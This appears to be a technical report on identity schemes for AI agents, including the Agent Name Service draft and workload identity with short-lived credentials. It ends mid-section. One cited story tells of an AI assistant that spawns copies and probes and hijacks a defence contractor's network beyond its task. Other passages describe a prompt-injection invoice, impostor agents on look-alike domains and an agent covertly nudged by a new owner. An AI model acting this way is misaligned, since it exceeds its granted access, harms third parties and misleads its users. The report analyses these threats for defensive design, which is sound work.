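# Identity for autonomous AI agents: lessons from domain names and web certificates

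## What an agent identity is and what the web already uses

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Companies now use agents to buy supplies, book travel and write code, and these agents often deal with agents that other companies run. An agent identity scheme lets each side find out whom it is dealing with. The scheme gives an agent an identifier, a string that refers to one agent, software version, organisation or person. It also gives the agent a credential, which is signed data or a secret that lets its holder prove a claim about the identifier. The party that checks the credential is the verifier.

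*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for naming agents after internet domains, describes a case that such a scheme has to handle. A company's payment agent receives an order to send $50,000 to the invoicing agent of one of the company's suppliers. To identify itself, the invoicing agent presents a web address and a valid certificate for it. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a cryptographic key to a name for a limited time. The payment agent must decide whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier. An attacker could have registered a domain that resembles the supplier's, put a fake invoicing agent behind it and obtained, in the ordinary way, a certificate that would pass every technical check.

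In a less obvious variant from the same proposal, the real supplier passes a security audit and then changes the model behind its agent. The address still works and the certificate is still valid, but the auditors never examined the code that now sends the invoices. The payment agent can therefore be dealing with the wrong company, or with the right company running the wrong software, and an identifier that prevents one of these mistakes may not prevent the other.

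### What an identifier could name

An identifier has to refer to something, and for an agent there are at least four candidates.

| What the identifier names | Meaning | What the payment agent could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy, with its own user and history | Whether this copy also sent last month's invoice |
| Version | A particular model with its software and settings | Whether auditors examined this code |
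| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent | Whom to call if the agent malfunctions |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | Whether the supplier stands behind the invoice |

For the wire transfer, the principal matters most. A small supplier may well rent its invoicing agent from a software firm, which would then be the operator. Even from a flawless check of the operator, the payer would learn which firm hosts the agent but not which of that firm's customers wants the money.

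Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, divide the field a little differently, into the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated by a principal. They warn that confusing these leads to mismatched solutions. The model is the most stable of the four and the least useful for telling agents apart. If a fingerprint of the model file were used as an agent's name, all agents of the same release would share that name, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. The configuration is more specific but easier to change, because an attacker who slips instructions into an agent's input can alter its behavior without changing the model.

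*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues that permanently tying an agent to an IP address, a device or a single model instance would make its identity depend on temporary conditions. If the agent moved to another server, everyone it had dealt with would stop recognizing it as the same agent.

Most companies have not yet made these choices. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% of organisations treating agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that give software access to a service), and the rest let agents borrow credentials meant for people. If ten agents share a key, the service's records show only that one of the ten acted, and an investigator has to find out which one by other means.

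### Copies, forks and agents that vanish

Identity documents for people rely on each person having one body. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show what can happen when an agent has no single body. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult another company's models, while a cluster of small agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routings, and nobody claims it.

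One could count the assistant and its copies as one agent or as eighteen. The build number does not settle which, because it identifies a version at best, and any agent could have sent the same string.

Arbel and colleagues draw from this a distinction between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, while thick identity sorts the agents themselves into separate, lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the agent that misbehaved. They think law will need both, because people cannot fully control what long-running agents do on their behalf, and penalties on people will therefore sometimes fail to deter. That argument depends on the contested question of how far the law should deal with agents directly. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) are unsure that accountability requires legal personhood for agents, because existing law on liability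 and property already reaches the people and companies behind them. Thin identity is enough for the payer in the wire case, who needs to know that the supplier will answer for the invoice and has little interest in how many copies helped write it.

Copying an agent causes problems even for thin identity. Hadfield and colleagues want a scheme to track an agent's genealogy when someone forks, clones or merges it, and to work for agents that live for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If an agent forks and the copy keeps the original's credential, a verifier cannot tell the two apart, and withdrawing the credential stops both. If each copy needs its own credential, some agents may finish their work before the issuer replies. Every choice of identifier involves this trade-off, though it is less severe for a scheme that names only the principal than for one that names every instance.

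### An early framework: IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and fairly complete account of what an agent identifier would involve. Earlier that year, *Visibility into AI Agents* had listed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logging as ways to learn who uses agents, where and why.

Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of a system. An instance corresponds to a user and a history of interaction, so it is roughly one chat session. Attributes are any other information that could affect a decision to deal with that instance, and might include a description of the system, safety test results, past incidents, the company that runs it, or the IDs of other instances it has created. They suggest an identifier with two parts,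 one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. The identifier therefore covers both version and instance, and leaves operator and principal to the attributes.

Chan and colleagues propose rules for identifying copies. They tentatively let a reloaded session keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may help predict what it does next. Two branches of one conversation get separate IDs, each linked to their common ancestor. An instance assembled from several others gets a new ID linked to its parts, and further training of a model requires a new system identifier. The links matter most when an agent creates helpers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent starts sub-agents with several AI companies and directs each to make scam phone calls. Police who have one sub-agent's ID can follow the links to the original agent and its user.

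The links are easy to avoid. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, the new session's record won't show the old one. People who run models on their own machines have no company to assign IDs.

The paper names three threats that an ID has to withstand:

- Tampering: an attacker alters the ID on its way to the verifier. Ordinary encryption of internet traffic deals with this.
- ID spoofing: an attacker makes up an ID and claims that a trusted author created it. Digital signatures let the verifier check who the author was.
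- Instance spoofing: an attacker takes somebody's genuine ID and attaches it to an instance of their own. The defence is to bind each output of an instance to its ID, for which Chan and colleagues point to existing standards that attach signed statements of origin to digital content.

The look-alike domain in the wire case fits none of the three. The attacker presents a genuine credential from a genuine issuer for a name the attacker controls, and the payer wrongly believes that the name belongs to the supplier. Chan and colleagues list trust in the ID's author as a separate condition, but they set it aside. They also set aside the accuracy of the attributes, which is where the supplier's unannounced change of model would fall. They had a current example of inaccuracy, since as of April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

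A sequel, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), separates three things the earlier paper combined: identity binding (linking an agent to a legal person), certification (vouching for its properties or behaviour), and the agent ID that carries both. The separation is an improvement because each can fail while the others still work. The paper also raises the question of when an issuer should revoke a certificate, since claims about an agent's behaviour may go out of date the longer it runs, but leaves the answer to later research.

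### How names and certificates work on the web

The payer's problem has existed on the web since the 1990s. The web's first layer of identity is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The person or organisation that holds the rights to a name is its registrant. Registrants usually get names through a registrar, a company that sells registrations to the public. A registry keeps the master record of all names under an ending such as .com. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, accredits registrars and has contracts with the registries for endings such as .com.

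A registrant holds a domain name by contract. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), the agreement with the registrar governs fees, transfers and renewals, so holding a name is closer to leasing it than owning it. ICANN's powers are also limited. Its *Domain Name Industry* disclaims responsibility for website content, spam and financial transactions, so someone who wired money to a look-alike domain would not get a refund from ICANN.

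In the wider, formal sense of the word, the "registry" for any part of the domain name system is whoever decides what goes into it, according to *DNS Terminology* (2024), a glossary from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards. A company that gives each of its agents a name under its own domain is therefore the registry for those names, and can assign, withdraw or reuse them as it likes.

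Certificates form the second layer. A website has a pair of matching cryptographic keys, one public and one that it keeps private. A certificate authority (CA) checks who controls the domain and signs a certificate that binds the public key to the domain name. A browser can then confirm that the server holds the private key.

CAs make their check through domain control validation, which Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, describes in *Challenge Types*. The CA sends the applicant's software a random token. The software either places a file containing the token at a set location on the web server or puts a value derived from the token into the domain's DNS records, and the CA looks for it there. The check for the file cannot rely on a secure connection, because the site may not have a certificate yet. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* explains that the CA repeats the check from several points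 on the network to make interception harder. The whole process is automated, and the applicant is not asked for a company name.

A certificate of this kind proves little more than control of a domain at the time of the check. Aas (2015), writing in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* as head of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, said that it carries no information about a site's reputation, safety or real-world identity. Many people still wanted CAs to refuse dangerous sites, but Aas replied that a CA can see little of what a site does after it gets its certificate, and that an attacker refused by one CA can go to a less strict one. Let's Encrypt did check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but stopped in January 2019. Browser users kept treating the lock icon as a sign that a site was trustworthy until Google decided to replace it in 2023. Google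 remarked that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS", the secure protocol that certificates make possible (quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*). There are stricter certificates, for which the CA also checks the organisation, but Courtney and colleagues note that software endpoints of the kind agents use rarely have them.

CAs also make mistakes, and attackers deceive them. Either can lead to misissuance, the signing of a certificate that the rules did not allow, such as one for a domain that the applicant does not control. To help detect misissuance, the web uses transparency logs, which are public records that their operators can only add to, with proofs that let outsiders detect tampering. Certificate Transparency, the web's system of such logs, has recorded at least 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Monitors read the logs and alert a domain's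 owner when a certificate for that domain appears, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce the system. Logs give the owner a chance to discover a misissued certificate if somebody is monitoring them, but they do not stop a CA from signing one. A supplier that monitors only its own domain would not be alerted to a certificate for a look-alike domain.

### Four questions and four designs

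Most of this machinery exists because names and keys change over time, and agents change faster than websites do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accordingly treats agent identity as a lifecycle problem, in which the format of the credential is secondary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for credentials with time limits that an agent cannot pass on, and for a clear policy on whether they expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation when an agent outlives the session that started it. Any scheme has to answer four questions:

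1. Expiry: when does an identifier or credential lapse, and what must the holder do to keep it?
2. Reassignment: can an identifier pass to a new holder, and does the new holder then receive the trust and permissions that the old one built up?
3. Revocation: who can withdraw a credential before its expiry date, and how soon do verifiers find out?
4. Public logging: can outsiders see which credentials an issuer has signed, and does anyone check?

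There are four main designs for agent identity. The Agent Name Service, the proposal behind the wire-transfer case, ties each agent to a domain name and records its certificates in a public log. Under workload identity, the platform that runs the software checks the process and issues it a short-lived credential. Self-certifying identifiers, which include some of the decentralised identifiers (DIDs) now in use, derive an agent's name from its holder's public key, so no outside authority has to confirm that the name and key belong together. The registry design, which Hadfield and colleagues favour, gives an agent a pseudonymous identifier, much like a licence plate, that a third-party registry can trace to a legally responsible person or company.

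## Tying agents to domain names, certificates and a public log

The supplier in the wire-transfer case already has a domain name, which appears on its invoices and in the email addresses the payer's staff have probably written to for years. If the supplier puts its invoicing agent at invoices.supplier.example, an impostor can't use that address without control of the supplier's DNS records or server. The payer can compare the agent's address with a name it already knows, and neither company has to join a new registry.

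GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) gives practical arguments for building agent identity on the web's existing infrastructure. DNS already answers more than a hundred million requests a second. Certificate authorities issue certificates automatically, and ordinary server software can request and check them. Each registration can also leave an entry in a public log, so outsiders can later find out who registered what and when.

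GoDaddy sells domain names, so it has a commercial interest in this design. In the same article, it listed the services it was building around agent names, including hosting, registration, certificate management and a marketplace that would charge a commission.

There is also a political argument. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem*, warns that without a shared standard each large platform will run its own identity system, and its agents will work best with the merchants and payment firms it prefers. Sine is GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, but the point holds regardless, because a company that owns its agent's address can move the agent to another host and keep the address. When the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced its support for the design, an executive of Infoblox, a DNS company, went further and said that it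 has "no gatekeeper". This overstates the case, because a registrant that fails to renew loses the domain.

The main proposal of this kind is the Agent Name Service (ANS). Courtney and colleagues, who work at GoDaddy, Cisco, a small AI firm and the software-security non-profit OWASP, published its second version as a draft in April 2026.

### What an ANS name contains

The draft's running example is a customer-support agent with this name:

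ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com

An agent's name starts with a prefix that is the same for every agent, followed by a version number, which is always three numbers separated by dots, and then an ordinary domain name. When the company changes the agent's software, only the version number changes.

Earlier designs put more information in the agent's name. In GoDaddy's proof of concept, a text-analysis agent was called mcp://sentimentAnalyzer.textAnalysis.AcmeCorp.v1.0.example.com, which included its communication protocol, function and owner. A change to any of these would have forced a new name. The second version moves these details into separate records. If AcmeCorp becomes MegaCorp, one record changes and thousands of agents keep their registrations.

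The shorter name includes the version and the domain but does not distinguish between running copies, so fifty copies of version 1.5.0 would all have the same name. The operator appears in a different field, the provider ID, which identifies whoever controls the domain. The principal appears only if the registration includes an optional Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for a company or other organisation.

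If a small supplier rents its invoicing agent from a software firm, the provider ID would identify the firm and the LEI would identify the supplier. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge a gap here, since the firm is registering an agent in someone else's name. The supplier can close this gap by signing a statement that authorises the registration, but the draft does not require one.

### How an agent gets registered

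A registration authority handles the process. Despite the similar name, it is a different body from the registrar that sells domains. It checks who controls the domain, arranges the certificates and reports the result to a transparency log. Any organisation may run one. A registration goes as follows:

1. The company that hosts the agent sends a request with the domain, the version number, at least one address where other software can reach the agent, and a public key for the agent. The host creates the matching private key itself, and the registration authority never has access to it.
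2. The registration authority tests whether the host controls the domain, using the same automated check as a web CA. The authority also looks for DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that protects DNS records from forgery. If DNSSEC is missing, the authority issues a warning and carries on.
3. The authority obtains two certificates. A public CA signs a server certificate for support.example.com, the same kind that a website uses. A private CA signs an identity certificate for the full name, including the version.
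4. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log. The record contains the name, the fingerprints of both certificates (short values calculated from their contents) and the method of the domain check. Nobody can take the entry back after this step.
5. The authority gives the host the certificates and the text of several DNS records to publish. One record tells other agents which protocol to use and where to find a description of the agent. Another, the badge record, links to the log entry. A third contains the fingerprint of the server certificate.

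The draft contradicts itself about whether the host publishes the DNS records before or after the log entry is created. In its step-by-step account, the host publishes them afterward. But in its list of registration states, the authority verifies the records before the registration becomes active, and activation triggers the log entry. The order matters to anyone who reads the log, because the sample entry lists DNS records under "dnsRecordsProvisioned", and in the step-by-step account the host would not yet have published them.

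Each agent needs two certificates because the web's rules do not allow one to do both jobs. A publicly trusted server certificate may contain a domain name but not an ans:// address, so a public CA cannot certify an agent's version. A private CA can, but other people's software does not trust it by default. Each verifier must first install the private CA's root certificate, which the project's software kit does automatically. The argument from existing software therefore holds only for the server certificate, which any web library can check, because the identity certificate needs this additional setup.

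A registration moves through six states.

| State | Meaning | Does entering it create a log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| PENDING | The authority has not finished its checks | No |
| PENDING_DNS | The host has proved control of the domain, and the authority is waiting to verify the DNS records | No |
| ACTIVE | The agent is in operation | Yes |
| DEPRECATED | Users of the agent should move to another version | Yes |
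| REVOKED | The certificates are no longer valid, permanently | Yes |
| EXPIRED | The registration has run out and cannot become active again | Yes |

An organisation that automates the DNS for its own internal domains can skip the PENDING_DNS state. A renewal also creates a log entry, but the agent stays in the ACTIVE state. If the host cancels a request before activation, the log has no entry for it.

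### Bronze, Silver and Gold checks

Courtney and colleagues let each verifier decide how much to check, because a $5 payment may not justify as much effort as a $50,000 payment.

| Tier | What the verifier checks | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate is valid for the domain | A server that has no valid certificate for the name |
| Silver | Also, the certificate's fingerprint matches the one in the domain's DNS records | A certificate that a CA wrongly issued to somebody else |
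| Gold | Also, the log contains the agent's registration | An agent that nobody registered, or an altered registration |

The tiers describe what a verifier did, so two verifiers can reach different tiers with the same agent, and an agent cannot truthfully advertise itself as Gold.

Silver works only for domains that use DNSSEC, because without it an attacker could forge the fingerprint. If a domain lacks DNSSEC, the verifier must ignore the fingerprint and fall back to the ordinary certificate check. For Gold, the verifier must reach the log, unless the agent supplies a signed receipt from the log with its description. If there is no receipt and the log doesn't respond, the verifier drops to the Silver checks and records this. An attacker who can block access to the log could presumably force this downgrade.

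An attacker with a look-alike domain can pass all three tiers. Registration requires a domain, a version, an address and a key, all of which the attacker has. The domain check succeeds because the attacker controls the domain, both certificates are genuine, and the log accurately records the registration. The payer does get more evidence than an ordinary certificate offers. The log might show that the agent registered recently, the domain would have no history of completed payments, and the registration might include no LEI. But unless someone instructs the payment agent to take this evidence into account, it will find a valid Gold result and send the money.

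The version check is also weaker for the agent that calls than for the one that answers. The caller presents its identity certificate, which names its version, while the answering agent presents its server certificate, which names only the domain. The caller is supposed to compare the server certificate's fingerprint with the log entry, but the draft lets several active versions of an agent share one server certificate. When they do, the caller can't tell from a matching fingerprint which version answered. In the wire case, the payer is the caller, so it might be unable to confirm that the invoicing agent is running the version the auditors examined.

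### What happens when the software changes

Every change to an agent's code or configuration requires a new version number and a new registration. To register even a one-line fix by hand, a developer would have to create a key pair, request a certificate, wait for the domain check, install the certificate and edit the DNS records. The software kit reduces these steps to one command.

Version numbers can only go up, so if version 1.0.1 has a bug, the company registers its older code again as 1.0.2 and then revokes 1.0.1.

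The draft's target for a registration authority is 1,000 registrations an hour, or 168,000 a week. A million agents that each changed once a week would need six such authorities. The scheme registers each version of an agent, not each copy, so an agent can start a hundred copies of itself without any new registration, but the log can't show which copy did what.

The old version stays active after the new one appears, and the registration authority sets no deadline for retiring it. GoDaddy's earlier proof of concept revoked the old version's certificate at once. The newer rule gives customers time to switch, but a version with a known flaw can keep a valid registration until its owner withdraws it.

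More seriously, the arrangement relies on companies to report their own changes. Courtney and colleagues say their mechanisms prove which version someone declared and when. If the supplier replaces the model behind its invoicing agent but keeps the old version number, the certificates remain valid and the log entry still matches. The draft provides for a monitoring service, the Agent Integrity Monitor, which compares DNS records and published description files with the log. It doesn't examine the running code, so it would report no problem.

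The draft does not prevent an unannounced change of model, one of the two failures it begins with. It lists proof of what code is running as future work. The scheme is still useful, because a company that lied about its version would leave a signed, dated record of the lie. Some supporters promise more than the draft supports. Sine writes that ANS lets every business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, and the Linux Foundation said in June 2026 that users could verify whether an agent's code remains "authentic and unchanged".

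### What happens when the owner changes

In ANS, reputation belongs to the domain. A separate service, called a trust index, can collect an agent's record of settled payments and disputes under support.example.com and carry it over from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0. Each log entry also refers to the version it replaces. If reputation belonged to each version instead, an agent with thousands of successful transactions would lose its record after every bug fix. But a new version inherits its predecessor's reputation even if it runs an entirely different model.

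A new owner of the domain could benefit in the same way. Sine gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One of those suppliers buys the agent, leaves the software and domain unchanged, and nudges the agent to recommend that supplier's products, while the company still sees the same name.

The draft has three ways to detect a change of control:

- Re-validation: the registration authority repeats the domain check whenever a registration comes up for renewal or the version changes.
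- Registration data: the Agent Integrity Monitor watches the public record of who registered the domain, as far as the registrar discloses it.
- Provider conflict: if somebody with a different provider ID registers a version on a domain that already has an active agent, the authority notices that the two IDs disagree.

When the authority detects a change of control, it must revoke the earlier registration and record this in the log. But it could take months to detect a sale or a lapsed domain, because an agent that never changed its version could go that long between domain checks. The registration in the draft's sample log entry, for example, runs from 5 March to 5 October 2026.

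If nobody renews an expired domain, the agent's address stops working and the domain check fails. The authority treats repeated failures as a security event and revokes the registrations under that domain.

Suppression is a milder measure for suspicious changes to DNS records or description files, such as when a record that used to point to the agent's description now points to an unknown site. Monitors have to distinguish such a mismatch from a server that is temporarily unreachable, and under the draft, they should notice DNS changes within 24 hours. They publish signed reports with evidence but cannot revoke anything themselves. The registration authority must not act on a single monitor's report, because a competitor could otherwise get a rival's agent suppressed with one false complaint. Once enough monitors agree, the authority checks the evidence itself and publishes a suppression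 notice in the log. Search services for agents then drop the agent from their listings.

Suppression, unlike revocation, can be reversed, so it makes sense to start with suppression when the cause may be a configuration mistake. But suppression mainly affects the listings, so a payment agent that already had the invoicing agent's address would have to check the log to find out that the agent had been suppressed.

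### Limits that the draft acknowledges

The registration authority establishes only who an agent is, so a newly registered agent with no record can have a valid identity. Courtney and colleagues leave it to other parties to assess conduct. Auditors report on how a company manages its systems, perhaps once a year, and other services collect payment records and disputes, which can change within seconds. Competing trust indexes would combine all this into scores.

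A second limit is that one organisation may run both the registration authority and the log that records its work. An attacker who compromised that organisation could forge registrations without an independent check. The draft proposes to publish a summary value of the log on an outside public ledger at intervals, which would make old entries hard to rewrite but would not prevent a false entry from being recorded in the first place. It would also let an agent use one company's registration authority and another company's log. This requires several operators to agree to work together, and the draft lists such a federation under future work.

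The private certificates are also exempt from the rules for public ones. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on standards, limits how long a public certificate may last. That limit does not apply to the private CA that issues the identity certificates, and the draft sets no maximum. A private CA could issue an identity certificate that lasts ten years if its own policy allowed it.

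ANS doesn't cover permissions either. When an agent acts for a person, a separate token carries the proof that the person authorised the action. The payer can use the identity check to confirm that it has reached the supplier's invoicing agent, but another system has to determine whether that agent may change the supplier's bank details.

### Other schemes that use certificates or domains

Some drafts put more information in the certificate. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that every agent certificate include a trust score from 0 to 100. The score falls by a set number of points per hour unless the agent gives fresh evidence of good behaviour. An agent that starts at 80 and loses five points an hour would drop below 60 during its fifth hour, and any service that requires at least 60 would then have to reject it. The certificate can also list the tools the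 agent may use, its spending limits and the model it runs on. An agent that creates a helper can give it only part of its own permissions.

APKI certificates last one hour by default, and a public log records them. Unlike ANS names, their names identify each running copy of an agent. Sharif argues that a certificate that is only valid or revoked suits agents badly because a new agent from an unknown company deserves less trust than one with a long record. That is reasonable, but a certificate that grades trust makes its issuer responsible for judging conduct, a role Aas rejected for web CAs. ANS keeps trust scores outside the certificate, so verifiers can choose a scorer they trust and switch to another later.

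A simpler second draft by the same author, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), replaces the score with five levels. An agent at level 0 may only read and observe, an agent needs level 3 to make payments, and actions at level 4, such as deleting data, require a person's approval each time. A certificate may also contain the address of a kill switch that signals the agent's platform to stop the agent. Certificates for long-running agents can last up to 365 days, so a level that was accurate at issue may be badly out of date by the time the certificate expires.

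DNS-AID lets agents look up where to connect to each other, while ANS is meant to show whether they should trust what they find there. A company can use both for the same domain. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched DNS-AID as a project on 27 May 2026, with GoDaddy among the members. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) points out that each scheme spreads its information over several DNS records. An agent therefore has to make several lookups and combine the results before it can start a conversation. The paper also notes that DNS-AID requires DNSSEC, which ANS only recommends.

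Web Bot Auth is much simpler and needs no registration authority or new certificate. A company publishes a public key at its own domain, and its bot signs each request it sends to a website. The website fetches the key from the domain and checks the signature. This identifies the domain responsible for the request but not the version of the software, and there is no log of past registrations to consult.

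The registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data, uses domains only to organise its listings. Whoever proves control of example.com can publish tools under the prefix com.example. This prevents others from listing tools under that prefix, but it does not give a tool a credential to present when an agent connects to it.

### From draft to Linux Foundation project

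ANS moved to the Linux Foundation in 2026. The April draft was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and had no formal standing there. Such drafts expire within six months, and this one did so on 15 October. By then the Linux Foundation had announced that it would take on the project, which it launched on 10 November with a seven-document specification and a technical steering committee.

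The launch announcement called the specification "now formalized", but the project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the same documents as drafts under active development. The home page is probably the better guide for anyone planning to build on them. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote for a French news service, the documents are at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. A GoDaddy employee proposed on 16 November to change their status to "Active", and the project had not adopted the change three days later.

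Le Fil IA also reports changes from the April draft. The identity certificate, which used to be compulsory, is now optional, and so is the DNS record with the server certificate's fingerprint. An agent that checks another agent now looks for a log entry for the other agent's certificate, a registration that is still valid, and proof that the other agent holds the private key. The log check, which belonged to the Gold tier in the draft, is now part of normal verification. The rules for LEIs, the draft's main way to connect a domain with a particular company, are postponed. For now, the payer in the wire case would therefore get better evidence about the domain but little new evidence about who owns it.

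There is little evidence that ANS is being used. The Linux Foundation names eleven supporting organisations and two tools: AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, which can verify ANS identities, and ANS Finder, which helps agents search for one another. The summary of its announcement doesn't include the number of registered agents. There is more demand for agent certificates in general. Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by the security company HID Global in which 16% of enterprises said they were issuing certificates to AI agents. The figure covers certificates of any design, including those that companies use only on their own networks.

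## Treating agents as software that gets short-lived credentials

The payer in the wire-transfer case can't see inside the supplier's servers, but it chose the machine that runs its own payment agent, installed the code and can watch the process run. Under workload identity, the platform that runs an agent uses this knowledge to check the process, then gives it a credential that expires within minutes or hours. If the agent is still working when the credential expires, the platform issues another.

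The approach comes from cloud computing, where companies run thousands of small programs, called workloads, that start and stop all day. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly in several copies at once. WIMSE is the IETF working group on identity for software that spans several systems.

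*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents and proposes no new protocols. When Kasselman and colleagues presented the draft to the IETF, they summed it up as "Agents are workloads" and criticised the tendency to invent new protocols for AI. They work at AWS, OpenAI, Zscaler, Okta, Ping Identity and Defakto Security, and the last three sell identity products. The WIMSE group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by 9 September 2026. The draft therefore has more standing in the IETF than the April draft of ANS ever had, though it is not yet a standard.

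### Why let credentials expire

Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which outnumbered the human ones by 144 to 1. Nobody can manage that many passwords by hand. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most companies run agents on service accounts, whose long-lived credentials sit in configuration files and carry permissions that nobody reviews. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post by the US standards agency NIST, points out that an API key does not prove who is using it. Anyone who finds the key in a log file can use it.

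A thief who copies a ten-minute credential has at most ten minutes to use it. The issuer also has less need to revoke it, because it may expire before a warning could reach every verifier. A helper agent that runs for four minutes and deals only with its own company's systems needs no public name, so competitors can't count the company's agents by reading a public log.

Companies already use the technology for ordinary software. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, says that Uber, Stripe and Netflix run SPIFFE, the main open standard for workload identity. It also concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for fixed workloads inside a company's own clusters. There is less evidence of its use for agents. Otsuka and colleagues name one company, Block, that uses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. OAuth is the standard that lets people give software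 limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose Maria, who works in the payer's accounts department, asks a procurement agent to check a supplier's invoice and prepare the payment. Her company uses SPIRE, the standard software for issuing SPIFFE identities. The task could go as follows:

1. SPIRE checks the machine. A small helper program on the machine proves to the central SPIRE server where it is running. As proof it can use a document from the cloud provider, a secret from the original setup or a security chip.
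2. The helper checks the process. The procurement agent asks it for a credential and needs no password to do so. The helper asks the operating system which account the process runs under and which software image it came from, then compares the answers with the values that administrators registered. A rogue process on the same machine would give the wrong answers.
3. SPIRE issues the identity. The agent receives a credential for a name such as spiffe://corp/agents/procurement, valid for minutes. If the credential is a certificate, the agent and the payments service can each prove who they are and open an encrypted connection.
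4. A gateway exchanges Maria's token. Maria received a token with all her permissions when she logged in. The gateway swaps it for a narrower one that names both Maria, as the user, and the agent, as the party acting for her. This token might let the agent read invoices and prepare one payment of up to $50,000 in the next ten minutes.
5. A subagent gets less. The procurement agent starts a subagent to compare the invoice with the purchase order. The subagent gets its own identity and a token that only lets it read that order. If the invoice contains hidden text that tells it to send money, it has no permission to do so.
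6. Everything expires. Once the work is over, nobody has to remember to delete an account or cancel a key.

The first three steps deal with the agent's identity. SPIFFE handles only identity, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes, so a company needs a separate system for permissions.

The exchange in step 4 gives the agent a token that names both it and Maria, so the payments service can check that the agent may prepare payments and that Maria may spend from this budget. If the agent used Maria's original token, the records would show that Maria did everything. If it used only its own identity, somebody could trick it into spending from a budget that Maria has no right to touch. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for companies that run agents in the cloud, recommends the exchange for this reason.

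### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has mostly looked at agents inside companies. In February 2026 it published a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public, among other things:

- whether the information in an agent's identity should change with each task or stay fixed
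- whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries
- how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys
- how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do
- how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them

NIST asked open questions, but the standards it was considering already leaned towards workload identity. They included SPIFFE, OAuth, MCP and a system for creating and deleting accounts across services. The list contained no scheme based on domain names or self-certifying identifiers, although Booth and colleagues invited other suggestions.

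The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on these comments for *Back to the Future*, a post published in August. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. According to NIST, SPIFFE and OAuth already provide mechanisms for this inside companies, and WIMSE is adding to them.

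NIST is less confident about agents that run on an employee's own computer. If Maria starts an agent on her laptop under her own account, the operating system will report that the process belongs to Maria. The check in step 2 would then have little evidence to use, and the agent could do anything Maria can. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Consumer agents are even harder to handle, because a shop has no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. If a customer has given the agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

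On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed on 27 October. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage when NIST announced Galluzzo's talk for 10 November, so companies do not yet have the tested example designs promised in the concept paper.

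Even when those designs are ready, they will not help the payer judge the supplier's invoicing agent, because Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase.

### When the other agent belongs to a stranger

Suppose the supplier's agent identifies itself as spiffe://corp/agents/invoicing. That name is enough inside the supplier's systems, but the payer cannot tell which company "corp" is and lacks the key to check the supplier's signature.

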